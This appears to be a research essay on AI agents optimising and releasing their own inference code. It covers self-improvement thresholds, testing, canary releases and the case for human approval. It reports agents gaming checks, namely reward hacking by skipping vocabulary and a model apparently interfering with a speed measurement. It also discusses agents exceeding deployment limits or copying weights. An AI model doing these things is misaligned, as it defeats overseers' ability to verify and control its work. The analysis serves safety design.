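$$\underbrace{\text{return to research}}_{\approx\,1} \times \underbrace{\text{effect of capability on research}}_{\text{unknown}} \times \underbrace{\text{effect of algorithms on capability}}_{\approx\,6.5} > 1.$$

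Each factor compares growth in one quantity with growth in another. The return to research is about 1 because, on their figures, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The 6.5 comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute. One extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. They think four times is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to reach the threshold. Below the threshold, progress can continue, but its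 growth rate falls if outside inputs stay fixed.

This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. If everything else stays the same, using that estimate instead of a tripling lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%. But a survey of technical workers found productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain comes to about 4% per point, well below either threshold.

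In the model, the effect of capability on research equals the exchange rate γ multiplied by inference's share of R&D spending. To reach the 15% threshold with γ at 0.3, companies would have to spend just over half of their R&D budgets on inference for research. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough. These results support the paper's conclusion about the present, but the loop may be getting stronger because companies are using much more inference for research than they did a year ago.

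In a separate note, METR (2026), two of the paper's authors are more cautious about the future. They call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and training compute, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Under other assumptions, growth becomes explosive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a "singularity" within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. The simulation assumes complete automation of software research, but Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the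 model is "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic also finds that the model does not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

Anthropic's finding covers its AI research as a whole, so kernel work could have sped up much more than the average. The company is also assessing its own model. In addition, a model can speed up research considerably without crossing a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration.

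The Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. It says models will become central to AI development, but adding agents and compute will lead to more waste and repetition. SEIS offers some support, since agents repeated a mistaken claim from earlier reports, which delayed speculative decoding. But a working version spread quickly once agents could read one another's code, so better organisation may reduce the problem.

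Progress on inference code may well differ from progress in AI research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, and give optimising inference as an example. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until the parts it can't improve limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law.

A spurt of speedups can also end because little room for improvement is left, as when a kernel already runs close to the hardware's limit. Training algorithms have had far more room, and the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Agents may therefore speed up inference code quickly for a while, then have to turn to training methods for larger gains, where testing an idea can require an expensive training run.

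## What full self-optimisation would require

OpenAI's models have done much of the work of optimising the code that serves them, but people apparently still controlled what went into production. A system that worked without people would also have to release its own changes, notice faults and recover from them, possibly while running on the code that had failed.

### Eight steps

The table divides full self-optimisation into eight steps. An "independent test" is an experiment run by researchers outside the company that made the agent's model. In those tests, the agents worked on inference code for models other than their own.

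| Step | What agents have done | What people still do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the source code and matching hardware | Worked on engines and GPUs they were given | Grant access and pay for the GPUs | Independent tests; company statement for a model's own code |
| Learn about live traffic | Analysed production traffic at OpenAI | Decide which data the agent may see | Company statement |
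| Choose a target | Decided which parts of an engine to change | Choose the engine, the goal and the limits | Independent tests |
| Write the change | Written kernels and whole engines | Give instructions, sometimes the main idea | Independent tests |
| Check it | Found and repaired some of their own faults | Write and revise the final tests | Independent tests, with mixed results |
| Release it in stages | No public case for a model's own serving code | Approve the release | None |
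| Monitor it | Watched a draft model's training and dealt with failures | Watch the live service | Company statement, about training only |
| Return to the old version | Undone changes during experiments, though unreliably | Set up automatic recovery | Independent tests, none on a live service |

An agent that can change inference code might also be able to copy the model's weights and users' conversations, because that code handles both. A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate test cluster with artificial conversations. The cluster needs the same type of GPU as the live service, because a kernel tuned for one type can be slow on another.

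However, artificial conversations make some optimisations harder to tune. Zhong and colleagues compared two settings for speculative decoding on Claude Opus 5.5's Gemma server in ServerBench. Proposing three tokens at a time did better in tests on synthetic text, but proposing seven did better in tests on answers from the workload. The server scored 3.0% and 3.9% higher with seven on two new samples of the workload. An operator might accept a loss of that size to keep users' conversations private.

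### A fault in the agent's own engine

An agent that releases a faulty version of the engine it runs on may become worse at reading the logs, which would not happen to a human engineer. If the engine crashes, the agent stops too, but the failure is obvious and a simple program can restart the old version. A fault that makes the model slightly worse is harder to deal with because the agent keeps working and its answers still look reasonable.

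One of Claude's engines in SEIS had a fault of this kind, which made Qwen much worse at finding information in long texts but not at maths. Claude itself ran on different software, but suppose an agent released the same fault into its own engine. To find the cause, it would have to pick out a few relevant lines from long logs and thousands of lines of code, which is close to the ability it lost. It would still do well on short test questions, so it might conclude that the engine was fine.

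Adding reviewers doesn't solve this problem if they all run on the same engine. In the Bun rewrite, two copies of Claude reviewed each change a third had written. This can catch errors that one copy makes by chance, but a fault in their shared engine could impair all three.

The operator can avoid this by keeping a few servers on an old version and using them to run the agent that diagnoses faults. Those servers also need their own KV cache, since a damaged cache entry can remain after the code that wrote it has been removed. The program that restores the old version should be ordinary software that works even when no language model is available.

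### How small losses add up

An engine can also get worse so gradually that no single change looks harmful. Suppose a model answers 80% of a large set of questions correctly, and the first round of optimisation lowers this by 0.8 percentage points. A weaker model also overlooks more faults, so suppose that every point already lost adds 0.08 points to the next round's loss. The total loss after *n* rounds is then

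$$L_n = L_{n-1} + 0.8 + 0.08\,L_{n-1} = 10\,(1.08^n - 1).$$

The operator's test rejects any engine that scores more than 2 points below a comparison engine, so the result depends on which comparison engine the operator uses.

| Round | Loss in this round | Total loss | Test against the previous engine | Test against the original engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.7 | Pass | Pass |
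| 3 | 0.93 | 2.6 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 1.60 | 11.6 | Pass | Fail |
| 13 | 2.01 | 17.2 | Fail | Fail |

In this invented example, testing each new engine against the original stops the decline in round 3, while testing it against the previous engine lets twelve rounds through, by which time accuracy has fallen to about 65%. Real losses would be less regular, since some changes would cancel out earlier errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much an agent's optimisation work suffers when its engine gets slightly worse.

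A fixed reference also makes the loss easier to measure. The 660 maths questions in SEIS left an uncertainty of about two points in either direction, so a test of that size would usually miss a loss of 0.8 points. If answers vary as much as they did there, an operator would need roughly 9,000 questions to detect such a loss four times out of five, but far fewer to detect a cumulative loss of 8 points.

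SEIS already uses a fixed reference, the original mini-sglang. A company can't keep the same reference forever, because a model with new weights needs a new one. Engineers should build each new reference from a plain, slow implementation, since the latest optimised engine may contain old faults.

The reference is useful only if the agent can't change it. The scoring program and some of the questions therefore have to stay out of the agent's reach, as in the benchmarks. If a language model judges part of the result, that model should run on the reference engine too.

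### Who writes the tests

Tests that were thorough for the original engine become less thorough as agents rewrite it. An engine that produces one token per pass doesn't need a test for discarding wrongly guessed tokens, but it needs one once an agent adds speculative decoding. Features can also interfere with one another, and an engine with five features that it can switch on or off while running has 32 possible combinations.

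Xu and colleagues revised the SEIS tests themselves, and describe letting agents revise them as "a natural next step". An agent that has just rewritten a cache should have a good idea of where the new code might fail, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a demanding test for its Gemma server. But agents often test much less. Zhong and colleagues found that in ServerBench runs that failed the final checks, agents kept 40% of their design changes without testing them on a relevant workload, compared with 13% in runs that scored at least twice the best baseline.

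An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. If it doesn't consider that two requests may start with the same text, it probably won't handle or test that case.

A worse outcome is that the agent changes what counts as success. Xu and colleagues classed skipping part of Qwen's vocabulary as reward hacking because they expected engines to run the full model. An agent in charge of the evaluation could have decided that English maths was the whole task, and the same engines would have passed. Even without intending to cheat, an agent that tried many versions of both the engine and the tests and kept the highest-scoring pairs would tend to end up with lenient tests.

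One compromise is to let agents add tests by themselves but require a person to approve any change that makes the evaluation more lenient, such as removing or loosening a test. Each new test would have to pass on the reference engine and fail on an engine with a known fault. Claude Opus 5.5's cache test, for example, could detect such a fault.

Even under this rule, useless tests could pile up and slow down every release. People would also still have to decide which losses are acceptable. For example, after a test measures how much worse a model has become in a rare language, someone would have to decide whether a lower serving cost justifies the loss.

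### Releasing a change and taking it back

Operators can try new code on live traffic before they rely on it. In a shadow test, the new version processes copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. In a canary release, the new version answers a small share of real requests. If errors or delays exceed a set limit, a program can send all traffic back to the old version, which is called automatic rollback. Together AI's *the production platform for open weight ai inference* describes a hosting service that offers shadow tests, canary releases and automatic rollback. Ordinary software can therefore carry out much of a release once someone has set the limits.

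A canary release has to run long enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests per second and sends 1% of them to a new version that crashes on one request in 100,000. After an hour, the new version has handled 36,000 requests, and the chance that it has crashed at least once is only 30%. After a day, a crash is almost certain. A wrong answer may never appear in the error count, so the operator also has to compare answers with the reference.

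Short trials can also make a server seem faster than it is. When Zhong and colleagues tested finished servers for five minutes, the average scores were 1.42 to 1.70 times those from half-hour tests, depending on the task. In 15-minute tests, they were 1.04 to 1.21 times as high. An automatic release program that relied on five-minute tests could approve a server that would soon be overloaded.

The trial's traffic matters as much as its length. One of Claude Opus 5.5's servers for the 27B model did well in development but badly in the final test, partly because the development sessions started with unusually little work. The researchers checked 128 other samples from the workload generator and found that only about 4% started with less. That took under eight seconds on a CPU, so a release program could easily run a similar check before accepting a result.

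The same run shows that going back to an earlier version isn't always safe, so a good fallback needs a long record of handling real traffic. The agent was working on a repair for the overloaded server, but the repaired version was still warming up as the deadline approached. The agent therefore went back to the version that had completed a single 15-minute test, and that version then failed to deliver most of its tokens on time.

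Rolling back to an old engine can also disrupt conversations in progress. If the new version stored the KV cache in a different format, the old one can't read it and has to reprocess those conversations from the beginning. A rollback on a busy service could therefore cause a sudden rise in prefill work when the service is already having problems.

### Who can release changes now

Together AI's compiler is the closest thing to a commercial service that keeps rewriting its own inference code. The company's *Polymorphic Inference* describes it as a way to use agents to "keep production inference tuned" as models, traffic and chips change. According to Cross, the agents can test hundreds of candidate kernels in a run, and the company wants to cut the time to optimise a new model from weeks to one night. But an engineer has to approve every change before release, however well it did in testing.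 Cross adds that the company has not published details of how the review works.

OpenAI has said that engineers remain responsible for deployment, though this may not cover the kernel work. Routing is less clear, because OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helps its team "constantly tune" the rules that distribute requests but doesn't say whether someone approves each new value. A company would probably first automate releases that only adjust a number within limits engineers have set, because they are easy to reverse and can't introduce new code.

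Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for AI self-improvement, but these mainly concern the pace of AI research. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps every researcher at the company as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it brings about a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold also concerns a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

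Faster serving code could contribute to such an acceleration, but changing that code doesn't by itself cross any of these thresholds. A model could release its own kernels every night and stay below all of them if research sped up only slightly. A company that wants to control whether a model can deploy code therefore needs a separate rule.

A model with deployment rights would also have to stay within them. Agents have sometimes broken experimental rules, as GPT-5.3 Codex apparently did when it interfered with the speed measurement in *InferenceBench*. An operator might allow an agent to send 1% of traffic to a new kernel after it passes every test. If the agent holds a password that works on all servers, nothing except its own behaviour prevents it from exceeding that limit. A safer design gives the agent no such password and has a separate program check the conditions and release the kernel.

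### Automatic release or human approval

Speed is the obvious argument for automatic release. If agents produce 50 changes a night and one engineer reviews them in an eight-hour day, each change gets less than ten minutes. The engineer can either hold up most of the changes or approve them with little scrutiny. Some changes also lose value while they wait: settings chosen for Monday's traffic may no longer be the best ones on Thursday.

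Human review may also catch fewer faults than expected. A data race in a kernel can be very hard to spot by reading the code, and automated tools are often better at finding such errors. Waiting for approval can also prolong a failure if an agent has a correct repair ready overnight and nobody is awake to approve it. Automatic rollback reduces this problem because the old version can run until someone can review the repair.

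On the other hand, a faulty kernel can affect every user of a model at once. Cross says Together AI has its rule because a kernel bug can bring down the whole service. An engineer can also question a goal built into the tests, as Xu and colleagues did when they read the code and found the missing vocabulary. Finally, an engineer's judgement doesn't depend on the engine under review. This advantage is specific to self-optimisation, and a second AI model has it only if it runs on separate software.

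The strength of each argument depends on the kind of change. For a batch-size setting within a tested range, human approval adds delay and probably little safety. For new kernels, changes to the cache and especially changes to the tests, current evidence supports requiring approval, because agents' servers have repeatedly passed the agents' own checks and then failed other checks. Companies could measure how much approval contributes by secretly adding known faults to the changes that engineers review and counting how many the engineers catch that automatic tests missed. If they caught almost none, there would be little reason to require human approval for every kernel.
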